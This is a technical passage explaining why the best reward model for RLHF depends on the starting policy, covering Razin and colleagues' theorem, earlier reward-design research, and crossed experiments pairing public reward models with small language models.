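The better reward model still depends on the initial policy if a developer divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation under that policy. The initial rates for P become 0.18 with the ab model and 0.02 with the cd model. For Q they become 0.0007 with the ab model and 0.24 with the cd model.

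### The theorem

Razin and colleagues state the general result for tabular policies, which have a separate logit for each output. The short form (Theorem 3 in their paper) is that there are two reward models and two families of initial policies with the following property. For every policy in the first family, training with the first reward model raises the ground-truth reward by $\gamma$ within a bounded time, while training with the second can take arbitrarily long. For every policy in the second family, it's the other way round.

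The full form, Theorem 6, defines the families and gives the bounds. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Fix a prompt $x$ and a starting level $V_0$ of ground-truth reward, and pick two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ whose ground-truth rewards both exceed $V_0+\gamma$. Then choose a constant $c$ between 0 and 1 and a number $T \ge 1$, which can be as large as one likes. The first family is

$$\Pi_1 = \Big\{\pi : \;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)] = V_0,\;\; \pi(y_1|x)\ge c,\;\; \pi(y_2|x)\le \tfrac{1}{T^2}\Big\}$$

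and $\Pi_2$ is the same with $y_1$ and $y_2$ swapped. Policies in $\Pi_1$ produce $y_1$ fairly often and $y_2$ almost never. The theorem provides a reward model $r_1$ suited to $\Pi_1$ and a reward model $r_2$ suited to $\Pi_2$. For any initial policy in $\Pi_1$, the time to gain $\gamma$ satisfies

$$t_\gamma \le \frac{2|S|}{(1-\rho)^3}\Big(\frac1c-\frac1\rho\Big)\ \text{ with } r_1, \qquad t_\gamma \ge \frac{|S|}{\sqrt2}\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\,T\ \text{ with } r_2,$$

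$$\text{where}\quad \rho = \frac{V_0+\gamma+1}{r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y_1)+1}.$$

For policies in $\Pi_2$, the ranking of the two reward models reverses. The lower bound grows in proportion to $T$ and the upper bound doesn't depend on it, so making the rare output rarer widens the guaranteed gap without limit. Both bounds are also proportional to the number of training prompts, $|S|$, because each prompt gets a $1/|S|$ share of the gradient and training a tabular policy on one prompt doesn't affect its outputs for the others.

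The condition on $V_0$ rules out the explanation that policies in one family learn faster simply because they start out better.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by constructing two reward models. The first, $r_1$, gives $y_1$ a high score and every other output the same low score. The second, $r_2$, does the same for $y_2$.

The slow half follows from the lower bound on training time in the previous section. If the two scores from $r_2$ differ by $g$, and a policy produces $y_2$ with probability $q$, the reward variance is $g^2q(1-q)$. In $\Pi_1$, $q$ is at most $1/T^2$, so the standard deviation is at most $g/T$. For tabular policies, the minimum training time is inversely proportional to this standard deviation, so it grows in proportion to $T$, which is why the definition of $\Pi_1$ uses $T^2$.

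The fast half needs a separate argument, because high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. Razin and colleagues follow the probability of the favoured output through training. Take one prompt and no KL penalty, let $p$ be the probability of $y_1$, and suppose that $r_1$ scores $y_1$ at 1 and everything else at −1. Their formula for the movement of a tabular policy's probabilities then gives

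$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 + 2p^2\sum_{y\ne y_1}\pi(y)^2 \;\ge\; 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

so $p$ only ever rises. The quantity $\rho$ is the value of $p$ at which the policy is certain to have gained enough. Even if every other output had the worst possible ground-truth reward, −1, the average would be $p\,r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y_1)-(1-p)$, and this reaches $V_0+\gamma$ exactly when $p=\rho$.

Until $p$ gets there, $1-p$ is at least $1-\rho$. Dividing the inequality by $p^2$ shows that $1/p$ falls at a rate of at least $2(1-\rho)^2$. It has to fall from at most $1/c$ to $1/\rho$, which takes at most

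$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)^2}\Big(\frac1c-\frac1\rho\Big)$$

The theorem's upper bound has the same form with a larger constant, and it also holds with a small KL penalty. The constant $c$ ensures that the policy already has some competence. As $c$ shrinks, $1/c$ grows, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the fast reward model trains the policy quickly.

### Putting numbers in the bounds

Suppose there is one prompt, no KL penalty, a starting level of $V_0=0$, a desired gain of $\gamma=0.5$, and two target outputs with a ground-truth reward of 1. Then $\rho = 1.5/2 = 0.75$, and the factor in front of the upper bound is $2/0.25^3 = 128$.

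The constant $c$ must be below 0.5 here, because a policy that produced $y_1$ half the time could average zero only if all its other outputs had a ground-truth reward of −1, and $y_2$ has a reward of 1. With $c=0.49$, training takes at most 128 × (2.041 − 1.333) ≈ 91 units of time with the fast reward model and at least 0.156 × $T$ units with the slow one. The upper bound for the fast model is below the lower bound for the slow one only when $T$ exceeds about 580, which means that the policy produces the disfavoured output with a probability below 3 in a million. For a policy that starts with $c=0.1$, the upper bound rises to about 1,100, and the probability of the disfavoured output has to be below 2 in 100 million.

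The theorem guarantees a reversal only when these thresholds are met, but reversals can happen well short of them. One happens in the four-output example, where P still produces c and d 10% of the time each, and Q produces a and b 1% of the time each. The theorem's bounds are also very loose when they apply. Suppose both reward models score their favourite output at 1 and everything else at −1. Solving the equation for $p$ then gives a fast time below 3 units and, when the disfavoured output has a probability of 3 in a million, a slow time above 50,000 units. The theorem guarantees only that the slow time exceeds 91 units.

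The condition on the KL penalty is more restrictive than it looks. The upper bound holds only if

$$\lambda \le \frac{c(1-\rho)^3}{16\big(\frac{1}{2e}-2\ln \min_y \pi_{\theta(0)}(y|x)\big)}$$

where the minimum is the probability of the initial policy's least likely output. With the numbers above, that probability is at most 3 in a million, which limits $\lambda$ to about 0.00002. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens and outputs 512 tokens long has some output with a probability of at most $50{,}000^{-512}$, and the limit falls to about 0.00000004. In effect, the fast half of the theorem describes training without a KL penalty.

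### Coverage

The reversals in the theorem and in the four-output example both come from coverage, which is whether a policy gives non-negligible probability to the outputs that a reward model distinguishes. The ab model correctly scores a above b, but Q hardly ever produces either. Similarly, $r_2$ can identify a good output, but policies in $\Pi_1$ almost never produce it.

Training on the ground truth itself, which separates a from b and also c from d, would give an initial rate of 0.085 for P and 0.1201 for Q. Each figure is the sum of the rates with the ab model and the cd model, so the ground truth is the best of the three for both policies. Both families of policies would also learn quickly from a reward model that gave high scores to both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The theorem therefore allows one reward model to suit many policies, but it shows that two reward models need not rank in the same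 order for every policy.

One could object that nobody would train with reward models like $r_1$ and $r_2$. If no two outputs are equally good, each reward model ranks at most a fraction $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of all output pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs. For a language model, this fraction is practically zero.

The better reward model can change with the initial policy even when both reward models rank every pair of outputs correctly. Suppose four outputs have ground-truth rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Reward model A scores them 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and reward model B scores them 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0. Policy 1 nearly always produces either the best output (25% of the time) or the third-best (75%), while policy 2 produces the second-best 75% of the time and the worst 25%. Both policies have an average ground-truth reward of 0.5. The scores of policy 1's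 two main outputs differ by 0.99 under A and 0.02 under B. For policy 2, the differences are 0.02 under A and 0.99 under B. Each policy initially learns about 50 times faster with the reward model that gives the larger difference, which is A for policy 1 and B for policy 2.

Rescaling would help in this case. Both reward models separate the two outputs that each policy produces, and only the size of the gap differs, so dividing the scores by their standard deviation would make the models equally effective on this prompt. With the ab and cd models, rescaling left the reversal in place because it doesn't change how often a policy produces each output.

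### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves only that the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the initial policy changes. Razin and colleagues choose the reward models and the families of policies together to produce that reversal. The proof doesn't estimate how often the ranking of two public reward models would reverse between two ordinary language models, or how much a developer would lose by choosing the wrong one. Learned reward models rarely give exactly the same score to almost every output, so a policy will usually learn something from a real one, even when the largest score gaps are among outputs the policy rarely produces.

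The restriction to tabular policies could make the reversals look larger than they are in practice. Because a neural network shares parameters between outputs, a policy that rarely writes $y_2$ could still move toward it through similar outputs that it writes more often, if the reward model also gives them higher scores. The paper's $r_2$ is defined in a way that rules this out. The paper uses tabular policies because the upper bound requires a proof that training is fast, and such proofs are hard to get for objectives with many peaks and flat regions.

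The assumption of exact gradients works in the opposite direction. An exact gradient includes a tiny contribution from $y_2$ at every step, however rare $y_2$ is. A training run that draws two outputs per prompt in each of six passes gets only 12 outputs for each prompt. If an output has a probability of 3 in a million, the chance of drawing it at least once is about 1 in 28,000, so most runs would get no signal from $r_2$ on that prompt.

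These gaps between the proof and practice are why the paper also includes experiments with real language models and public reward models.

### Rewards that suit the learner

Reinforcement-learning researchers studied how rewards affect the speed of learning long before RLHF. They usually studied agents that take many actions in sequence, such as a robot crossing a room, and get a reward only when they reach a goal. Such an agent may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but this can backfire. An agent that earns a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for steps away from it can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

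Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer can choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. With a discount factor $\beta$, which makes later rewards count for less, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

These terms cancel over a whole path except at the two ends, so an agent gains no extra reward by returning to where it started. The extra reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the optimal behaviour worse unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

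These results concern where learning ends and don't address how long it takes. They also cover few of the differences between reward models in RLHF. If a complete output counts as one action that ends the episode, a potential can only add the same number to the reward of every output for a prompt, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The ab and cd models differ in ways that no potential could produce.

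Some agents learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for these agents, adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as keeping the original reward and starting from different Q-values. A reward that speeds up one agent may therefore add little for another whose initial Q-values already contain the same information.

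A second line of work treats the choice of reward as a search problem. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto observe that reinforcement learning is a theory of maximising reward that doesn't specify where the reward comes from. They base their answer on evolution, in which an animal's fitness is its reproductive success, but the animal learns from more immediate signals, such as the taste of food or the satisfaction of curiosity. Hungry rats, for example, will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat.

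Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Let $A$ be an agent, $\mathcal{R}_A$ the set of reward functions it could use, and $P$ a distribution over the environments it may face. When the agent learns in an environment $E$ with a reward function $r$, its lifetime produces a history $h$, and a fitness function $F$ scores that history. The optimal reward function is

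$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The optimal reward depends on the agent $A$. Specifying $A$ means specifying its learning algorithm, its internal representations and all its parameters, so two agents with the same fitness function can have different optimal rewards. An agent with a short life or a weak algorithm may do better with a reward that differs from fitness, because it has to learn from that reward in the time available. In RLHF, the ground-truth reward corresponds to fitness, and the agent learns from the reward model. Theorem 3 is a narrow case of the same problem, in which the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains two reward models, the algorithm is fixed, and the optimal choice changes with the initial policy alone.

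Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how useful a reward is to a particular learner. They imagine a teacher who knows a good target policy and designs rewards for the learner. Ideally, the teacher would judge each reward by the learner's performance after an update with it, but computing this for every candidate takes a lot of computation. They therefore approximate the effect of one gradient step for a tabular policy. For a learner that considers only immediate rewards, the approximation in state $s$ multiplies two differences for each action and weights the product by the action's squared probability. The first difference is how much better the action is than the learner's average, as judged by the target policy. The second is how much more the designed reward gives the action than the learner's average.

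With a single state and a single step, this is the formula used above for the initial rate of ground-truth gain, so the four initial rates for P and Q also measure how informative the two reward models are for the two policies. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues proposed an earlier criterion that also aimed to speed up learning but ignored the learner's current policy.

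The 2024 paper compares the two criteria in small navigation tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms and gets a reward of 10 only for the final move at the goal. The experiment first trains one learner that starts by choosing all four moves equally often, then five learners with different starting policies, each prone to wrong moves at some doorways. One teacher recomputes the reward during training to suit the learner's current policy. The others use a fixed reward: the original one, one that only preserves the optimal behaviour, or one from the earlier criterion. Averaged over 40 runs, learners with the adaptive reward learned to behave well much faster, and the advantage was larger for the group with varied starting policies. The adaptive reward also did better in a second task, where the agent has to pick up a key before walking to a goal.

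These experiments support matching rewards to learners, but their conditions were easy. The agents had only a few moves to choose from, and the teacher knew the true reward and an optimal policy for the task. In RLHF, a developer who already had an optimal policy would not need to train a model. Devidze and colleagues also warn that a reward that keeps changing could make learning unstable.

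## Experiments that train several policies with the same reward models

Razin and colleagues designed the theorem's reward models and policies so that the ranking of the reward models would reverse from one policy to another. Testing whether the ranking of public reward models also changes with the policy requires a crossed experiment, which trains every policy with every reward model. They ran one with six policies and four reward models. A different reward model did best for each of the three policies with about 1 billion parameters, but the same one did best for all three policies with about 3 billion. Reward variance explains part of this pattern.

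### The set-up

Four of the policies began as pretrained models: Pythia-1B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned them on 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts, each paired with whichever of two outputs ArmoRM preferred. The other two are the Instruct versions of the Llama models, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The experiment used them without this fine-tuning.

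Razin and colleagues picked four public reward models with widely different RewardBench scores: RM-Gemma-2B (65.4), RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5), GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9). The two with Gemma in their names are unrelated as reward models. The GRM models, published on Hugging Face by the user Ray2333, are trained with an extra text-generation objective meant to keep their scores accurate on unfamiliar kinds of output.

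Razin and colleagues did the reinforcement learning with the RLOO algorithm on another 8,284 UltraFeedback prompts, with two outputs per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Each run lasted two epochs, which in the software library they used amounts to one full pass over the prompts. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 runs, and then repeated the experiment with GRPO on the three smaller policies.

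Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth. To measure a policy, they sampled 10 outputs per prompt and averaged their scores. They had normalised the scores from ArmoRM and each reward model on the outputs of the initial policy. A gain of 0.28 therefore means that the average score rose by 0.28 standard deviations of the scores ArmoRM gave to that policy's outputs before training. If those scores were normally distributed, this would move an output from the median to about the 61st percentile.

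### Which reward model did best

The table gives the ground-truth gain for each combination, with its standard deviation over three runs. The reward variance for the initial policy is in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 ± 0.004 (0.528) | 0.176 ± 0.006 (0.405) | 0.173 ± 0.009 (0.544) | 0.108 ± 0.017 (0.549) |
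| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 ± 0.006 (0.562) | 0.280 ± 0.003 (0.500) | 0.320 ± 0.014 (0.600) | 0.274 ± 0.010 (0.644) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 ± 0.007 (0.323) | 0.105 ± 0.003 (0.261) | 0.097 ± 0.004 (0.299) | 0.101 ± 0.003 (0.336) |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 ± 0.011 (0.518) | 0.140 ± 0.005 (0.419) | 0.131 ± 0.007 (0.527) | 0.094 ± 0.008 (0.540) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 ± 0.011 (0.453) | 0.248 ± 0.006 (0.397) | 0.248 ± 0.003 (0.472) | 0.243 ± 0.006 (0.552) |
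| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 ± 0.007 (0.301) | 0.096 ± 0.007 (0.249) | 0.091 ± 0.004 (0.279) | 0.094 ± 0.007 (0.320) |

GRM-Gemma-2-2B has the highest mean on Pythia-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The paper's main text covers these three policies. Its appendix covers the larger ones, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B has the highest mean on all of them.

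Two of the six wins are too small to count. On Pythia-1B, the error bars of GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B overlap almost completely. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the error bars of all four reward models overlap. In the other four cases, the winner's error bar does not overlap the others, though the error bars are rough estimates because there were only three runs.

Even with the tie on Pythia-1B, no single ranking of the reward models fits all the smaller policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B ties for first on Pythia-1B and ranks first on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, but it has the lowest mean of the four reward models on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

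The clearest reversal is between RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produces larger gains on Pythia-1B and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produces larger gains on the other four policies. Their error bars overlap only on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Whether GRM-Gemma-2-2B ranks above or below each of these two reward models also depends on the policy, though in one case the error bars barely separate. RM-Gemma-2B never beats another reward model by a margin that clears the error bars, so ranking it last is consistent with the results for all six policies.

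With GRPO, the gains on the three smaller policies were:

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.067 ± 0.014 | 0.131 ± 0.002 | 0.101 ± 0.005 | 0.080 ± 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.281 ± 0.029 | 0.290 ± 0.017 | 0.274 ± 0.013 | 0.279 ± 0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.159 ± 0.003 | 0.150 ± 0.009 | 0.139 ± 0.002 | 0.140 ± 0.018 |

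GRM-Gemma-2-2B on Pythia-1B is now the only winner whose error bar doesn't overlap any other. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B drops from a clear first place to the lowest mean, and all four error bars overlap. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the winner's error bar overlaps all the others except RM-Tulu-V2-8B's.

However, RM-Tulu-V2-8B is still clearly ahead of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B and clearly behind it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as it was with RLOO. This reversal is the best evidence in the experiment that the order of two public reward models can depend on the policy.

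On their poster, Razin and colleagues put the result more strongly, saying that the same reward model works well for one language model and poorly for another. "Poorly" is relative, because all 24 combinations with RLOO and all 12 with GRPO raised the ground-truth reward. Nothing in the tables resembles the arbitrarily slow training in the theorem.

Choosing the wrong reward model reduced the gain moderately in most cases. With RLOO, a developer who always used GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, would have got the best mean on four policies. On the other two, the gain would have been 13% and 16% below the best. With GRPO on Pythia-1B, the same choice would have lost about half of the available gain.

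### The same reward model on different policies

If reward variance drives learning, a given reward model should produce the largest gains in the policies on which its scores vary most. The three smaller policies fit this prediction when trained with RLOO. With GRM-Gemma-2-2B as the reward model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a variance of 0.261 and a gain of 0.105, Pythia-1B has a variance of 0.405 and a gain of 0.176, and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B has a variance of 0.500 and a gain of 0.280. The policies fall in the same order on both measures with the other three reward models.

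The four matching orders are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all come from the same three policies. Anything else that makes the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B learn quickly would produce the same pattern with every reward model. Llama-3.2-1B is also newer than Pythia-1B, and Meta trained it on far more text.

The prediction mostly fails on the larger policies. With three of the four reward models, Pythia-2.8B has a higher reward variance than the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama gains between 63% and 89% more. Llama has both the higher variance and the larger gain only with RM-Gemma-2B. The Instruct model has the lowest variance, and it gains least with three reward models and ties with Pythia-2.8B on the other.

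With GRPO, the pattern doesn't hold for the smaller policies either. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still has the lowest variance, but it gains more than Pythia-1B with all four reward models, and the error bars never overlap. Its gains are 28% to 43% larger than with RLOO, while Pythia-1B's are 26% to 55% smaller. The Instruct model's improvement is consistent with GRPO's division by the standard deviation compensating for narrow score gaps, but that division doesn't obviously explain why Pythia-1B did worse.

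Gains are also hard to compare across policies because scores are normalised separately for each one. A gain of 0.2 can mean different improvements on ArmoRM's original scale for Pythia and Llama. If ArmoRM's scores were spread twice as widely over Pythia's initial outputs as over Llama's, the same improvement on the original scale would produce half the normalised gain for Pythia.

Reward variance has a similar problem. The Instruct models' low normalised values (0.249 to 0.336) could mean that their answers to a single prompt get similar scores, or only that these models do much better on some prompts than others.

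Besides their variance, the Instruct models differ from the rest in having been through Meta's own post-training, so they probably start at a higher level and have less room to improve. This may explain some of their small gains, but the GRPO results suggest that it doesn't fully explain the small gain of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With GRM-Gemma-2-2B, that model gained 0.105 under RLOO and 0.150 under GRPO, so RLOO had not brought it to its limit.

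### Different reward models on the same policy

Comparing reward models on one policy avoids the problem of units, because every ground-truth gain uses the same scale, and it keeps the starting level the same. RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B make a useful pair because which one has the higher variance depends on the policy. The table divides each figure for RM-Tulu-V2-8B by the figure for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B under RLOO, so a value above 1 means that RM-Tulu-V2-8B has the higher figure.

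| Policy | Ratio of reward variances | Ratio of proxy gains | Ratio of ground-truth gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 1.07 | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 1.02 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 1.04 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.92 |

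The reward model with the higher variance produces the larger ground-truth gain on four of the six policies. Chance alone would produce a count of four or more about a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

The two failures occur on Pythia-2.8B and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B has the higher variance. Both policies raise their proxy score about a third faster with it than with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the ground-truth gain, measured by ArmoRM, is a smaller fraction of the proxy gain. On Pythia-2.8B, that fraction is 34% with RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 58% with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. These two cases are compatible with the theory, since high variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction.

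Variance predicts proxy gains fairly well. On every policy, ranking the four reward models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by proxy gain, except for at most one swap of adjacent models. The one clear exception is GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has 30% more variance than GRM-Gemma-2-2B on Pythia-1B and 24% more on Pythia-2.8B but produces a smaller proxy gain on both.

Variance predicts the size of a difference much less well. On Pythia-1B, one reward model's variance is only 3% higher than another's, but its proxy gain is 68% larger. Some other property of the two reward models must account for most of that gap. One candidate is how easily the policy can move towards the outputs a reward model favours, which variance doesn't measure.

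The two Pythia models, which belong to the same family and were fine-tuned on the same data, give another reason for caution. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is clearly behind both GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B on the smaller model and clearly ahead of both on the larger one. Variance can't explain this reversal, because the reward variances have the same order on both models and none changes by more than 0.02.

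### High variance without accuracy

RM-Gemma-2B has the highest reward variance and produces the largest mean proxy gain on all six policies. But its mean ground-truth gain is the lowest on the four fine-tuned policies and the second lowest on the two Instruct models. Training on it improves the policies according to ArmoRM, but less than the rise in its own scores would suggest. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, its proxy gain of 0.870 is more than twice that of GRM-Gemma-2-2B, while their ground-truth gains are almost the same, at 0.243 and 0.248.

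Razin and colleagues attribute this to RM-Gemma-2B's low accuracy. On pairs of outputs from the initial policies, it agrees with ArmoRM between 64% and 68% of the time, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models. On UltraFeedback pairs, which other models wrote, its accuracy is 80.0%, almost the same as GRM-Gemma-2-2B's 80.2%. On Pythia-1B's own outputs, RM-Gemma-2B's accuracy is 63.9% and GRM-Gemma-2-2B's is 70.0%, and GRM-Gemma-2-2B produces a 63% larger ground-truth gain.

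The reverse also occurs on Pythia-1B, where GRM-Gemma-2-2B has the highest mean despite the lowest variance of the four (0.405, compared with at least 0.528 for the others). Its proxy gain is well below those of RM-Tulu-V2-8B and RM-Gemma-2B, but over half of it carries over to the ground truth.

Choosing the reward model with the highest variance would therefore have meant choosing RM-Gemma-2B every time and never getting the best result. Choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the policy's own outputs would have worked better. This rule selects the best-performing reward model for both Instruct models and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the best-performing reward model ties for the highest accuracy. For Pythia-1B, the most accurate reward model is RM-Tulu-V2-8B, whose result is within the error bars of the best. The rule clearly fails only on Pythia-2.8B.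 It is harder to apply, though, because measuring accuracy requires ground-truth judgments of the policy's outputs, while measuring variance requires only the reward model.

The narrow range of variances in the crossed experiment may make variance look less important than it is. On any one policy, the highest variance is only 1.3 to 1.4 times the lowest. Because the lower bound on training time depends on the cube root of the variance, a ratio of 1.4 changes the bound by about 12%. In the paper's single-policy experiments, the highest reward variance is roughly five to eight times the lowest, and a perfectly accurate reward model with very low variance trained the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. The crossed experiment contains no such extreme case, so differences in accuracy can easily outweigh differences in variance.

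### Training data, lineage and the choice of ground truth

The *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2 8B RM* lists UltraFeedback as the training data of RM-Tulu-V2-8B. The experiment took its prompts from the same dataset, so this reward model may have been trained on many of them. That could help explain why it has the highest accuracy of the four on UltraFeedback pairs, 86.0%, despite its modest RewardBench score. The card reports a RewardBench score of 73.6, slightly below the figure in the paper, with weak results on hard chat (59.2) and safety (57.9), which matter less for a policy training on UltraFeedback prompts.

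The shared data also suggests another explanation for the reversal between RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Tulu-V2-8B has the higher variance on all four policies that Razin and colleagues fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and the lower variance on both Instruct models. Fine-tuning taught the first four to write like the outputs in UltraFeedback, and a reward model may spread its scores more widely on outputs that resemble its training data. If so, the underlying cause is the match between the reward model's training data and the policy, and variance is one of the ways this match affects training speed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't include a version of RM-Tulu-V2-8B trained on different data.

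A reward model might suit a policy better if the two share origins. This may have helped GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on the smaller Instruct model, but it can't account for its success on the larger policies. Ray2333 made an earlier 3B model in the GRM series by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the six policies. *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* describes making the final 8B model by training an earlier version on more preference data, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was probably made the same way. However, its lead on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is within the error bars, and its largest lead among the bigger policies is on Pythia-2.8B, with which it shares no ancestry.

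The ground truth is itself a reward model, ArmoRM, with its own biases. ArmoRM and RM-Tulu-V2-8B both build on Llama 3 8B, so they may share some biases that people don't have. Four of the policies had also been fine-tuned on outputs selected with ArmoRM before reinforcement learning began. Razin and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with GRM-Gemma-2-2B in one of their single-policy experiments, with similar findings. They did not do this for the crossed experiment, so we don't know whether the same reward models would have performed best under a different ground truth.

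The policies are all small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the runs were short. The gains were measured only after two epochs, so a reward model that was behind at that point might have caught up later. A different reward model produced the largest gain on each of the three smaller policies, while the same one did on all three larger policies. Policy size could explain this difference, but three policies of each size are too few to establish a trend.

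### How much depends on the combination

A further calculation with the published gains removes two of these problems, the different units and the fact that some reward models are better overall. Dividing each ground-truth gain by the geometric mean of the four gains for the same policy cancels the policy's unit. Dividing the result by the geometric mean of that reward model's results over the six policies then cancels the reward model's general strength. The final number shows how well a reward model did on one policy compared with how well it usually did.

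On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B did 15% better than its record predicts. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did 18% better than predicted on Pythia-2.8B, where RM-Gemma-2B did 18% worse. RM-Tulu-V2-8B did 10% worse than predicted on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

These deviations are large compared with the differences in general strength. About 39% of the variation in log gains between reward models on the same policy comes from some reward models being better overall, and the other 61% comes from particular combinations of reward model and policy. Judging by the standard deviations over the three runs, random noise would account for only about 4% of the total. Part of the 61% arises because RM-Gemma-2B did especially badly on the Pythia models, which increased its deficit there without changing its rank. Without RM-Gemma-2B, however, the combinations' share rises to 88%, because the other three reward models are about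 equally good on average.

The same two divisions, applied to reward variance, show whether a reward model does unusually well where its variance is unusually high. The correlation is 0.42 for the proxy gain and 0.37 for the ground-truth gain. Both are positive, as the theory predicts, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. With so few combinations, a correlation of that size could also arise by chance, and it falls to 0.20 without RM-Gemma-2B. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs helps to identify the reward models that are better in general, but its correlation here is only 0.10, so it explains little of why one of them does unusually well on a particular policy.

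The experiment therefore supports the claim that the best reward model varied among the policies of about a billion parameters. It gives weaker support to the claim that reward variance is the reason, because most of what was specific to each combination of policy and reward model remains unexplained.

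## Comparisons across larger and stronger policies

The crossed experiment by Razin and colleagues used policies with up to about 3 billion parameters. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four larger policies, one with 32 billion parameters, with each of seven reward models. The same reward model did best on all four policies, and the overall ranking changed only among the three weakest reward models. The ranking changed much more within some categories of task.

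### Seven reward models on four policies

Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies: two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two models with 8 billion each, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B. All four were Instruct versions, which their developers had already post-trained. Dou and colleagues tested the trained policies on 20 public benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Their ground truth is therefore benchmark performance, whereas Razin and colleagues used a stronger reward model's score.

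Five of the reward models are conventional: two sizes of InternLM2-Reward, two sizes of Skywork-Reward, and WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback. The other two are versions of POLAR, which Dou and colleagues developed, so they were comparing their own models with other groups' models.

POLAR first learns to recognise whether two outputs come from the same language model. For each prompt, it is given two outputs from one model and one from another, and is trained to score the matching pair higher. A short second stage of training uses 150,000 examples ranked by people. During reinforcement learning, POLAR compares each of the policy's outputs with a reference answer and scores closer outputs higher. The conventional reward models score outputs without a reference.

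The table gives each policy's average over the 20 benchmarks, with the gain from training in brackets.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |
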